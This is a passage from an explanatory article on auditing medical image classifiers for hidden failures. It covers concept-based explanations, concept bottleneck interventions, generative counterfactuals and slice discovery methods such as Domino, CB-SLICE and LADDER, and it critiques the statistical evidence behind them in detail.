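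In many networks, this comparison has to use a layer before the last embedding, because the last embedding feeds into a weighted sum, which has the same gradient for every image. At that layer, S is identical for all images and every TCAV score is 0 or 1, so the scores can't differ between errors and correct predictions.

With more than two classes, the auditor also has to choose which output to examine. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). For level 1, the TCAV score was relatively high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level. The doctor the researchers consulted wanted the network to give this type of aneurysm less weight.

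That fits the impression that the network misuses aneurysms, but it doesn't quite explain the error. A high score for level 1 means that aneurysms raise the output for level 1, which by itself would make the correct grade more likely. A more direct test would measure how aneurysms affect the output for level 2 in the level 1 images that the network graded as level 2.

### Searching for changes that would correct a mistake

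TCAV examines one concept at a time over a set of images. Conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), from Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, start from a single mistake and search for a combination of concept changes that would correct it. The search looks for the weights w that minimise

L(y, t(b(x) + Σ w<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>)) + α|w|<sub>1</sub> + β|w|<sub>2</sub>

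Here b(x) is the image's embedding, v<sub>i</sub> is the CAV of concept i, and t is the part of the network that turns an embedding into a prediction. The loss L is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct diagnosis y. The other two terms penalise large weights and favour solutions that change only a few concepts. Weights of +0.6 for ulcers and −0.3 for hair would mean that more ulceration and less hair would help correct the mistake.

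Abid and colleagues also restrict the changes to plausible ones. The search can't add a concept that the image already seems to contain or remove one that seems absent. It also can't add more of a concept than the example images showed.

Researchers tested the method on 20 animal classifiers trained with a planted shortcut, such as dogs shown only in snow. They ran the search on misclassified images without the planted concept, such as dogs indoors. The planted concept was among the top three concepts in 95% of cases on average, compared with 4% for a classifier trained without the shortcut. Changing each concept separately did almost as well, at 91%.

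These were favourable conditions, because the list of concepts included the planted one. When Abid and colleagues left it out, the search returned concepts that resembled it or often appeared with it. An auditor therefore can't assume that the top-ranked concept is the real cause, especially if the list is short.

They also applied the method to a classifier for 114 skin conditions. Its training data for allergic contact dermatitis included 259 images of the lightest skin tones, 137 of intermediate tones and 24 of dark skin. For 23 of 24 misclassified images of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three most negative concepts, out of more than 170. That is far more often than expected by chance, and it fits the shortage of training images of dark skin. But the paper doesn't report the corresponding figure for correctly classified images, so it's unclear whether the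 concept distinguishes errors from correct predictions.

Their chest X-ray result has the same gap. They took a pneumothorax classifier trained only on frontal images and selected 150 lateral (side-on) images that it got wrong. The concept "lateral view" had the most negative weight in all 150, but there were only about six concepts to choose from and every image was lateral. The result supports the obvious suspicion that the classifier can't handle an unfamiliar view, but a comparison with lateral images it got right would make the evidence stronger.

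### What concepts explain DeepDerm's mistakes?

Daneshjou and colleagues used CCE with their SkinCon annotations to examine DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known skin cancer classifier from 2017. They learned CAVs for the 22 concepts that met the 50-image cut-off, then tested DeepDerm only on the DDI images because its training data overlapped with the rest of SkinCon.

DeepDerm had an AUROC of only 0.595 on these images. It was 0.649 for light skin, 0.632 for intermediate skin tones and 0.528 for dark skin, barely better than random guessing. Each group contained between 207 and 241 images. The study gives no confidence intervals for the three groups, so chance may account for some of the gap.

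In one example, the search found that DeepDerm would have been more likely to classify a malignant lesion correctly if the lesion had shown ulceration, telangiectasia (small visible blood vessels) or friability (tissue that looks likely to bleed). Dermatologists associate all three with skin cancer, so the result suggests DeepDerm responds to them appropriately.

An explanation based on ulcers doesn't reveal a fault in the way "less hair" or "less blur" would. Many skin cancers have no ulcer, and a good classifier should recognise them anyway. The explanation describes what would have made the cancer easier for DeepDerm to recognise, but the problem may be that DeepDerm failed to use a sign that was present. Daneshjou and colleagues present individual examples rather than totals over all the mistakes. An auditor would want to know how often each concept appears in the explanations, and whether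 that differs between skin tones.

They also built a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which converts an existing network's embedding into one value per concept and predicts from a weighted sum of those values. A higher value for a positively weighted concept makes "malignant" more likely.

| Concept | Weight | Concept | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer | +1.190 | Patch | −0.960 |
| Telangiectasia | +1.022 | Pustule | −0.836 |
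| Black | +0.746 | Scar | −0.711 |
| Purple | +0.489 | Dome-shaped | −0.130 |
| Friable | +0.307 | | |

Most of these weights make clinical sense, but the one for scars is doubtful. Scars are common in benign disease, yet skin cancer can return next to the scar from an earlier operation, and some rarer cancers look like scars. A model with this weight could miss these cancers. Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that the dataset probably contained few of them. Only four DDI images have a scar, which is too few to settle the question.

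The weights describe the new model and may not describe DeepDerm. The new model's final step was trained on different images, and its AUROC on intermediate skin tones was 0.727, compared with DeepDerm's 0.632. On dark skin it was 0.542, hardly better than DeepDerm's. Two models with such different results must rank many lesions differently, so a weight that explains an error in one may not explain an error in the other.

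### Concept bottleneck models and interventions

This problem disappears if the classifier under audit is itself a concept bottleneck model (CBM). A CBM first predicts a set of concepts from the image and then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to convert an ordinary neural network into one, provided that the training images have concept annotations. There are three ways to train it:

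- **Independent:** the part that predicts the diagnosis learns from the annotated concepts.
- **Sequential:** it learns from the concepts that the already trained first part predicts.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together, with a setting that controls how much concept accuracy matters relative to the diagnosis.

A user can intervene on a CBM by replacing a predicted concept with the correct value, after which the model recalculates the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays with models that used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing, to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The root mean square error was about 0.42 for CBMs trained sequentially or jointly, slightly lower than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. Correcting two concepts reduced the error to about 0.3.

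An intervention changes a value inside the model without changing the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could improve the prediction, but reducing the patient's swelling would not affect the arthritis.

Interventions can also fail. When Koh and colleagues gave concept accuracy very little weight in joint training, correcting the concepts increased the error slightly. The values in the bottleneck no longer matched the concepts they were named after, so the correct values were unsuitable inputs for the rest of the model.

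An auditor can summarize interventions by correcting one concept in every image and counting how many predictions change. The count should include images the model already classifies correctly. Suppose correcting "ulcer" turns 12 of 50 missed melanomas into detections but also turns 20 of 250 detected melanomas into misses. An auditor who looked only at the errors would conclude that better ulcer recognition would help. Across all 300 melanomas, however, the correction would add a net 8 misses, perhaps because the second part of the model has learned to compensate for mistakes in the first.

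Checking every concept takes a lot of expert time. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared rules for choosing which concepts to correct first. On bird photographs, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 when starting with the concepts whose predictions were least certain. On SkinCon, the best practical rule was expected change in target prediction (ECTP), though its advantage over random order was smaller.

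### Calculating the expected change in target prediction

ECTP estimates how much the diagnosis would change if someone checked a concept, before anyone knows what the check would find:

ECTP<sub>i</sub> = (1 − ĉ<sub>i</sub>) × D(ŷ<sub>i=0</sub> ‖ ŷ) + ĉ<sub>i</sub> × D(ŷ<sub>i=1</sub> ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉ<sub>i</sub> is the predicted probability that concept i is present, and ŷ is the original prediction. The model would predict ŷ<sub>i=0</sub> if the concept were set to absent and ŷ<sub>i=1</sub> if it were set to present. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new prediction is from the original. When the probability of malignancy changes from p to q, D equals q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

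Suppose a concept bottleneck model calculates the log odds of malignancy as −2 + 3 × ulcer + 1 × irregular border. For one melanoma, it predicts 0.2 for ulcer and 0.6 for irregular border. The log odds are −0.8, which gives a probability of 0.31, so the model misses the melanoma.

| Concept | Probability of malignancy if absent | D | Probability of malignancy if present | D | ECTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
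| Ulcer | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.83 | 0.584 | 0.8 × 0.032 + 0.2 × 0.584 = 0.142 |
| Irregular border | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.40 | 0.019 | 0.4 × 0.032 + 0.6 × 0.019 = 0.024 |

Checking for an ulcer is expected to change the prediction about six times as much as checking the border. If the melanoma has an ulcer, correcting that one value raises the probability of malignancy to 0.83.

ECTP uses the model's own concept probabilities, which is a weakness in audits because the score can be low when the model is confidently wrong about an important concept. If the model had predicted 0.02 for the ulcer instead of 0.2, ECTP for ulcers would fall from 0.142 to 0.018, about the same as for the border. An auditor who has concept annotations can avoid this problem by inserting the correct values.

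### Grouping errors with CB-SLICE

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use ECTP to find groups of related errors in a CBM. They presented the method at ICML, a major machine learning conference. It works on the validation images that the model misclassified:

1. For each true class, average the ECTP of every concept over the errors and keep the concepts with the highest averages.
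2. Describe each error by its predicted values for those concepts, converted to log odds.
3. Cluster the errors with a Gaussian mixture model, which represents the data as several overlapping clouds of points.
4. Find each cluster's keyword concepts, which are the concepts that would most change an image's membership of the cluster if someone altered them.

The clustering also favours groups whose images share both annotated and predicted concepts. An error group might therefore consist of lesions with an ulcer for which the model predicted no ulcer. For each keyword, the auditor can see whether the model predicted it as present and whether that prediction was correct.

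The first step doesn't compare the errors with correct predictions, so it can also select a concept that strongly affects every image.

The keywords help to separate two kinds of failure. In the first, the model predicts a concept wrongly. For example, one test model adds two handwritten digits, and CB-SLICE found a group in which it read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. In the second, the model predicts the concepts correctly but combines them wrongly. A model that classified faces as male or female made this mistake with blond men without a big nose. Blond hair without a big nose occurred in about 1.5% of the men and 22% of the women.

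An auditor can check whether wrong concept predictions caused an error by replacing them all with the correct values. In the two-concept example, if the missed melanoma has both an ulcer and an irregular border, the correct values raise its probability of malignancy from 0.31 to 0.88. The concept predictions caused the error, and the developer could look for more training images of ulcers. For another melanoma, with an irregular border and no ulcer, the model predicts both concepts almost perfectly. Its probability of malignancy is 0.27 with either the predicted or the correct values, so better ulcer recognition can't help this patient. The model may need more melanomas without ulcers in training, or an additional concept that distinguishes them from benign lesions.

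Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with Domino, an earlier slice discovery method, on datasets with known failure groups. Precision@10 is the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical images that belong to the known group matched to that slice. The table shows results for sequentially and jointly trained CBMs.

| Dataset | Domino, sequential | CB-SLICE, sequential | Domino, joint | CB-SLICE, joint |
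|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE scored higher in every comparison, but its concept annotations included the attributes that defined many of the failure groups, such as the background in the bird photographs and blond hair in the faces. Some of the improvement may come from these annotations rather than from the clustering.

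None of the four datasets contains medical images. A hospital would also need a CBM trained on reasonably complete and accurate concept annotations, which few medical datasets have. If the product being audited is an ordinary network, the hospital could train a CBM on similar data, but CB-SLICE would then explain the CBM's errors rather than the product's.

### Auditing five classifiers with generated images

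Changing the image itself requires neither a CBM nor a fixed list of concepts. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this approach to audit five dermatology classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The work appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

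The five classifiers were DeepDerm, the academic classifier ModelDerm 2018, the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, and a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma competition. For each classifier, the researchers trained one image generator on magnified skin images and another on ordinary photographs. Each generator learned to alter an image just enough to change the classifier's prediction while keeping the image realistic. It produced two versions of each original, one that the classifier called benign and one that the classifier called malignant.

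Two dermatologists compared the paired versions without knowing which version was which or which classifier was involved. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After each dermatologist had reviewed 100 pairs, the team turned their descriptions into a standard list to speed up the rest, but the dermatologists could still add new terms. Comparing two generated images, instead of one with the original, kept them from mistaking general side effects of the generator for something the classifier used.

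Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most frequently noted difference for every classifier. It was usually associated with a prediction of "malignant", as it would be for a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm on magnified images, which were not in its training data. Several classifiers also responded to the number of colours in the lesion and to atypical pigment networks, both of which dermatologists use.

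Features that had little to do with the lesion, such as hair, brown spots and the texture of the surrounding skin, also affected some classifiers. The same feature could push two classifiers in opposite directions. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by shifting the colours of 20,260 images with a simple formula instead of the generator. Different lighting or camera settings could therefore change a patient's result.

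In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it was consistently associated with "malignant" predictions. The effect was strongest in the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The researchers couldn't tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to lighting, since the generator might change both together. Either could cause more false alarms in patients with dark skin.

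This finding alone doesn't explain DeepDerm's AUROC of 0.528 on dark skin, because raising every score by the same amount would leave the AUROC unchanged. Something else must make it harder for DeepDerm to tell the lesions apart.

How often the dermatologists noted a feature is also only a rough guide to its influence. That frequency depends on how many images the feature is relevant to, what the generator tends to alter and what a person can see. A subtle change might strongly affect a classifier without the dermatologists noticing it.

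The main results combine correct and incorrect predictions, but DeGrave and colleagues also examined some individual errors. One of Scanoma's false positives was a dark lesion with an atypical pigment network, which the study's dermatologists would also have biopsied. Another was partly due to a lack of visible grooves in the surrounding skin. ModelDerm missed a melanoma that it might have recognised if the image had shown lighter pigmentation, more redness and less hair nearby. An auditor could find out which of these influences cause systematic errors by taking images with the same diagnosis and counting the dermatologists' descriptions separately for those each classifier got right and wrong.

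## How can an audit find failures that no annotation names?

Filters and concept statistics mostly depend on someone having already named and recorded an attribute. Slice discovery instead starts with a program that groups images that look alike. The auditor then checks which groups have high error rates, and finally someone tries to name what the images in those groups share.

### The steps of slice discovery

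Most methods follow roughly the same steps, including the one that led Olesen and colleagues to the ECG cables:

1. Run every image through a neural network and record its embedding.
2. Reduce the embedding from hundreds of numbers to fewer, which makes clustering faster. Some methods skip this step.
3. Cluster the images, so that those with similar embeddings fall into the same slice.
4. Rank the slices by error rate or another measure of performance.
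5. Describe what the images in the worst slices have in common.

The embedding determines which images count as similar. The auditor can take it from the classifier or from a separate model such as CLIP. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on everyday photographs. With trained classifiers, CLIP's embeddings gave a Precision@10 almost 15 percentage points higher than the classifiers' own. The difference was much smaller when the failure came from a shortcut, probably because a classifier that relies on a shortcut has to represent that shortcut in its embedding.

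### How Domino combines appearance and error

Ordinary clustering takes no account of errors, so it may split the images by something that has nothing to do with them. Domino adds the reference label and the prediction to the clustering. It fits a Gaussian mixture model by maximising

Σ<sub>i</sub> log Σ<sub>j</sub> P(S<sub>j</sub>) × P(z<sub>i</sub> | S<sub>j</sub>) × P(y<sub>i</sub> | S<sub>j</sub>)<sup>γ</sup> × P(ŷ<sub>i</sub> | S<sub>j</sub>)<sup>γ</sup>

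Here z<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of image i, y<sub>i</sub> its reference label and ŷ<sub>i</sub> the classifier's prediction. P(S<sub>j</sub>) is the share of images in slice j. The second factor is large if image i lies near the centre of the slice, and the last two are large if most images in the slice share its label and prediction.

The weight γ controls how much Domino's clustering depends on the label and prediction. At 0, Domino clusters by appearance alone. At high values, it produces slices with a single kind of outcome, such as false positives, but the images in each slice may have less in common.

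Suppose the classifier calls a benign lesion malignant. Slices A and B are equally large and contain only benign lesions, but the classifier calls 90% of those in A malignant and 10% of those in B. The image lies at the centre of B and half a standard deviation from the centre of A on each of the 128 numbers that describe its appearance, so B fits its appearance about 9 million times better (e<sup>16</sup>). A malignant prediction is only 9 times as likely in A as in B, so with γ = 1 the image goes to B. With γ = 10, the factor of 9 becomes 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion, and the image goes to A.

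Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 and advise lowering it if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the slices' error rates are too low. They fit 25 slices and keep those in which the shares of predicted classes differ most from the shares of true classes. This ranking could overlook a slice with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, because the two kinds of error cancel out.

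Domino describes a slice by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average for the slice's most common class, and finding the phrase whose text embedding best matches the difference. MONET compares two sets of images in a similar way. For chest X-rays, Domino's candidate phrases came from radiologists' reports.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 classifiers, each with a known failure group. Of these, 984 used photographs, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It missed most of the failures even under test conditions, and the researchers warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

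A much simpler method did better on shortcuts in photographs. It sorted the images into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, without using their appearance. If most of the missed pneumothoraces have no chest drain, the false negatives are already a good slice. An auditor who suspects a shortcut should probably look through the errors before running a more complicated method.

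### Finding planted failures in chest X-rays

In February 2026, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* extended Domino to use radiology reports and metadata as well as images. The researchers trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of chest X-rays, and planted three kinds of failure.

| Failure | Classifier | How the researchers planted it |
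|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Pneumothorax | Made support devices, such as tubes and lines, more common in disease-free training images (correlation 0.7) |
| Rare group | Cardiomegaly | Limited lateral views to 2% of the diseased training images |
| Wrong labels | Presence of a finding | Flipped the labels of 30% of the frontal training images with a finding |

They ran each test 100 times, each time drawing a new set of 1,000 training images and 300 test images. The failing group always made up 20% of the test images. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text, produced the embeddings. The researchers turned the metadata into short texts so that the same model could embed it, then joined the embeddings of the different inputs end to end.

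To name a slice, they gave each word t a distinctiveness score:

DS(t) = mean TF-IDF of t in the error slice − mean TF-IDF of t in the reference slice

A word's TF-IDF value rises with how often the word occurs in a text and falls with how many texts contain it, so "the" gets a low value. The reference slice contains correctly classified images of the same class. If "tube" has an average TF-IDF value of 0.12 in the error slice and 0.03 in the reference slice, its score is the difference, 0.09.

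The highest-scoring words were usually informative, such as "tube" and "line" for the shortcut and "lateral" for the rare group. For the wrong labels, "portable" came up consistently. Seeing the connection requires knowing that portable machines take frontal images, the group with the flipped labels.

The table shows the average Precision@10. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that belonged to the failing group, without any clustering.

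| Input | Shortcut | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Report | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

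Metadata alone did best on the rare group because they record the view, which practically identifies the group. They also record the view in the wrong-label test, but the score there was only 0.364, and more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. The researchers explain that the flipped labels also caused errors on images without a finding. Those errors outnumbered the errors in the failing group, and the mixture model is biased toward large clusters. Results improved for every input when the failing group made up 30% of the test images.

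Clustering clearly helped with the rare group. The gains on the shortcut were smaller, and only three of the seven inputs beat the baseline on wrong labels. The comparison also favours clustering, because each run could return up to five slices and the researchers scored the one that best matched the planted group. An auditor who doesn't know the failure in advance can't pick the best match this way.

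Precision@10 is also a useful measure only if a person who sees ten similar images draws the right conclusion from them. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested this and found that people shown a coherent slice did not always form a correct hypothesis about the model, and that different people formed different hypotheses from the same slice. For example, if the slice were ten lateral X-rays of patients with pacemakers, one auditor could attribute the model's errors to the view and another could attribute them to the pacemaker.

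### Fifteen slices of a real dataset

With a real classifier, nobody knows which failure groups exist. Bissoto and colleagues applied slice discovery to their cardiomegaly classifier and to CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert with unusually rich metadata. They used CLIP embeddings and simplified Domino by removing the reference labels from the clustering, so that it could also sort new, undiagnosed images.

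The researchers first tested the method by adding a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to the X-rays, each in 80% of the diseased training images and 20% of the disease-free ones. Without any information about these marks, the method separated the images into groups with the tag only, the lines only, both and neither. An audit that checked only for the lines would have missed much of the gap in performance. This was a fairly easy test because the marks were designed to have a strong effect.

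On the original images, they obtained 15 slices, with between 223 and 4,354 of the 22,281 test images in each.

| Measure | All test images | 17 metadata subgroups | 15 discovered slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.87 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 0.47 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.00 | 0.02 to 0.98 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

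The specificity range for the metadata subgroups excludes patients with oedema and patients with lung lesions because their reported specificities are inconsistent with their accuracies.

To interpret the slices, the researchers built a metadata profile for each one. They compared how common every attribute was inside and outside the slice, using Cohen's h for categories and the standardised difference in means for age and body mass index (BMI). They kept effects of at least 0.3 that were still significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The view and the projection had the strongest associations. Oedema was associated with seven slices, and sex had a mild association with five. These are six of the slices:

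| Slice | Profile | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, PA projection, pacemaker, Pacific Islander | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | Women, positive predictions, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A2 | Lateral view, unknown | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| A6 | Unknown | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
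| A0 | High BMI, men | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Bissoto and colleagues found no unifying concept for slices A5 and A6. Slices A4 and A14 have the same description ("support devices, unknown"), but their sensitivities are 0.39 and 0.15. The word "unknown" appears in seven of the 15 profiles. It may mean that nobody could tell what the images shared, or that a record was incomplete, since the researchers also used the word as a category for missing metadata.

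### How much of the gap comes from the predictions?

The clustering uses the classifier's predictions, so it can produce large performance gaps between slices even if the classifier works equally well everywhere. This may be why the discovered slices seem to reveal much larger failures than the metadata do.

If an auditor puts every positive prediction in one slice and every negative prediction in another, sensitivity is 1 and specificity 0 in the first slice, and the reverse in the second. This is true of an excellent classifier as well as a poor one. A5 resembles the first slice, since its figures imply that the classifier called 98% of its images positive.

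The accuracy range of the 15 slices, 0.61 to 0.92, has the same problem. Splitting the images by prediction alone would give almost the same range, because the results for the whole test set imply that about 58% of the positive predictions and 91% of the negative ones were right.

Bissoto and colleagues cite sensitivity and AUROC as evidence that differences in prevalence can't explain the gaps. They are right about prevalence, but AUROC also falls when a slice contains only high scores or only low ones, because the slice then lacks the easiest comparisons, those between a high-scoring diseased image and a low-scoring disease-free one. We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that the scores of diseased and disease-free images follow two bell curves of equal width. Curves 1.53 standard deviations apart reproduce the overall AUROC of 0.86 and come close to the overall sensitivity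 and specificity. With these curves, the AUROC would be about 0.69 among the positive predictions and 0.79 among the negative ones. A5, the only slice whose AUROC differed significantly from the rest, has an AUROC of 0.67 ± 0.03.

Measuring the slices on separate test images doesn't solve this problem, because the method also used the predictions on those images to assign them to slices. Statisticians call a closely related mistake double dipping. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes it, for cell biology, as using the same measurements to find clusters and to test the differences between them. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) notes that clustering forces differences between the groups. The original Domino is even more vulnerable to this problem because it also uses the reference labels. For example, a slice made up of false negatives has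 a sensitivity of 0 by definition.

A rough test can show which gaps are larger than a difference in the share of positive predictions would produce. If a slice differs from the rest only in that share, 58% of its positive predictions and 91% of its negative ones should still be right. The figures below are approximate because they come from rounded results.

| Slice | Share called positive | Expected accuracy | Reported accuracy |
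|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 98% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| A9 | 28% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| A2 | 12% | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| A6 | 6% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| A0 | 5% | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The gap for A5, by far the largest in the study, disappears, and so does the gap for A0. A10 can't be tested this way from the rounded figures, but its AUROC is slightly above the overall value, so its low accuracy probably also reflects many positive predictions.

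A9 and A2 still fall short by 4 to 5 percentage points. A2 is also the only slice where sensitivity and specificity are both below the overall values, and predicting positive or negative too often could not lower both. The lateral view alone doesn't explain A2's weaker performance, since the AUROC was 0.84 for all lateral images and 0.80 for A2. When the researchers repeated the analysis with BiomedCLIP embeddings, they again found a slice of lateral images with below-average sensitivity (0.43) and specificity (0.90).

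These two gaps are much smaller than the headline range, and could be due to harder cases or to scores close to the threshold, since the method used the classifier's graded scores and not just its yes-or-no answers. An auditor with the full data could test the score explanation by comparing images inside and outside the slice with the same score. If 70% of images scoring around 0.7 outside A9 are diseased, but only 40% of those inside it are, the choice of scores can't be the reason.

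A slice that fails the test may still contain a real problem, but its error rate isn't evidence of one. To check, the auditor has to name an attribute, select images by that attribute alone and measure the error rate again. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a hospital could send high-BMI men to manual assessment, because sensitivity in A0 was 0.10. But sensitivity was 0.47 in all morbidly obese patients and 0.48 in all men, the same as in the whole test set or slightly better. Sensitivity might be lower in morbidly obese men, but there is no evidence of this in the published subgroup results.

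The same objection applies to an earlier result on skin lesions. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang et al., 2025) reports a slice of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with only 5% accuracy. At least 680 of the benign lesions must have been misclassified as malignant, so the slice consists almost entirely of positive predictions. Low precision is expected because malignant lesions are very rare in that dataset.

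That study also found that raising γ widened the performance gap before it made the slices less coherent, and the researchers chose γ on that basis. But a higher γ gives the predictions more weight, so we would expect the gap to widen even without a hidden failure.

### Retraining on a discovered slice

An auditor can also test a slice by checking whether it helps repair the classifier. Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers among the images in A10. They suspected that the network was relying on the pacemakers, so they retrained it with groupDRO, a method that minimises the error in the worst-performing group. The only group information they gave it was whether each image belonged to A10. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

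If this result holds, a hospital could correct for an artefact without annotating it in the training images. But the test used only the 200 images with pacemaker annotations. Even if all of them showed a pacemaker and half had an enlarged heart, each of the two percentages would have a margin of error of about 6 points. A comparison on the same images can be more precise, but the study reports no confidence interval for the improvement. It also has no comparison with a network retrained on a random group of the same size, so the gain may have had little to do with pacemakers.

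### Using a language model to form hypotheses

*Beyond Metadata* argues that clinicians cannot tell from discovered slices what failed or why. It proposes CAPRA, which predicts attributes such as age group and image quality from the image itself, after calibration on a small set with real metadata. Every slice then has a name from the start, but the audit can find failures only along the chosen attributes. CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, has a similar limit because it names slices with concepts that the classifier has learned from annotations.

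A language model can suggest attributes that are not on any list. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use one as follows:

1. For one diagnosis, average the embeddings of the correctly classified images and subtract the average for the misclassified ones.
2. Retrieve the sentences from radiology reports that best match the difference. For medical images, they retrieve 100.
3. Ask a language model which attributes the classifier may depend on, and have it write test sentences for each one.
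4. Score every image by its similarity to the test sentences, and check whether images with low scores have a higher error rate than the class as a whole.

The language model receives only text. The sentences don't have to come from reports on the same images, so the researchers could audit a classifier on NIH X-rays with reports from MIMIC-CXR. For pneumothorax, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, which the language model (GPT-4o) proposed as an attribute. Accuracy was about 98% on pneumothorax images with tubes and 31% on those without. On medical images, LADDER's Precision@10 was about 50% higher than that of Domino and another earlier method.

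The tube result agrees with the other evidence on chest drains, but the 31% accuracy is probably too low. LADDER infers whether a tube is present by translating the classifier's own embedding into the embedding space of an image-text model. If the classifier misses a pneumothorax, the image may look less like a typical treated case in that space, whether or not it shows a tube. The slice "without tubes" would then contain too many missed cases, which would lower its measured accuracy. When Ghosh and colleagues later compared ways to repair the classifier, they reported 60.3% accuracy on pneumothorax patients without tubes for an ordinarily trained network, about twice the earlier figure.

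This problem doesn't arise when LADDER proposes attributes that the metadata already record, because the auditor can use the recorded values. For a mammography classifier, the language model searched patient metadata and the technical headers of the image files. It identified age, and accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients over 70 and the rest. It also identified the photometric setting, which determines whether low pixel values appear black or white. Every file recorded this setting, but few auditors would have thought to filter on it. Accuracy differed by 10 percentage points between the two settings.

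LADDER depends on text that mentions the cause of a failure, and radiologists may not mention ECG cables or a slightly blurred image if these don't affect the diagnosis. When the researchers used descriptions written by AI models instead, these worked about as well as captions on photographs but less well than real reports on chest X-rays. They recommend that clinicians confirm each proposed cause before anyone retrains the classifier.

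### Failures with no visible cause

Some failures may have causes that neither a radiologist nor a language model could describe. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, from October 2026, looks for such failures in the image's frequency spectrum. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad shapes such as the outline of the lungs, and high frequencies carry sharp edges, fine texture and noise. The researchers average wave strength at each frequency over all directions, which reduces the image to a short profile.

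They then cluster the profiles by correlation, so two images count as similar if their profiles have the same shape, even if one image has stronger contrast. The scanner, the sharpness of the image and the processing software can all affect this shape. The researchers argue that the usual embeddings may hide such differences, because networks are trained to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the diagnosis.

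The clustering uses neither predictions nor reference labels, so it avoids the objection to the CheXpert Plus results. The researchers divided the images into between two and ten clusters and measured how much the AUROC varied between them. As a control, they repeated this with random groups of the same sizes and with the same shares of diseased images. The AUROC consistently varied more between the spectral clusters than between the random groups, in some cases almost twice as much. The frequency profile therefore seems to be related to how well the classifier works.

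The evidence for specific failing slices is weaker. The classifiers were trained on CheXpert images, and the researchers tested them on three other datasets. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, the AUROC on NIH images was 0.835 overall and between 0.824 and 0.863 in subgroups by age, sex and projection, but 0.645 in the worst spectral slice. The researchers found that visible and demographic differences did not readily explain such gaps.

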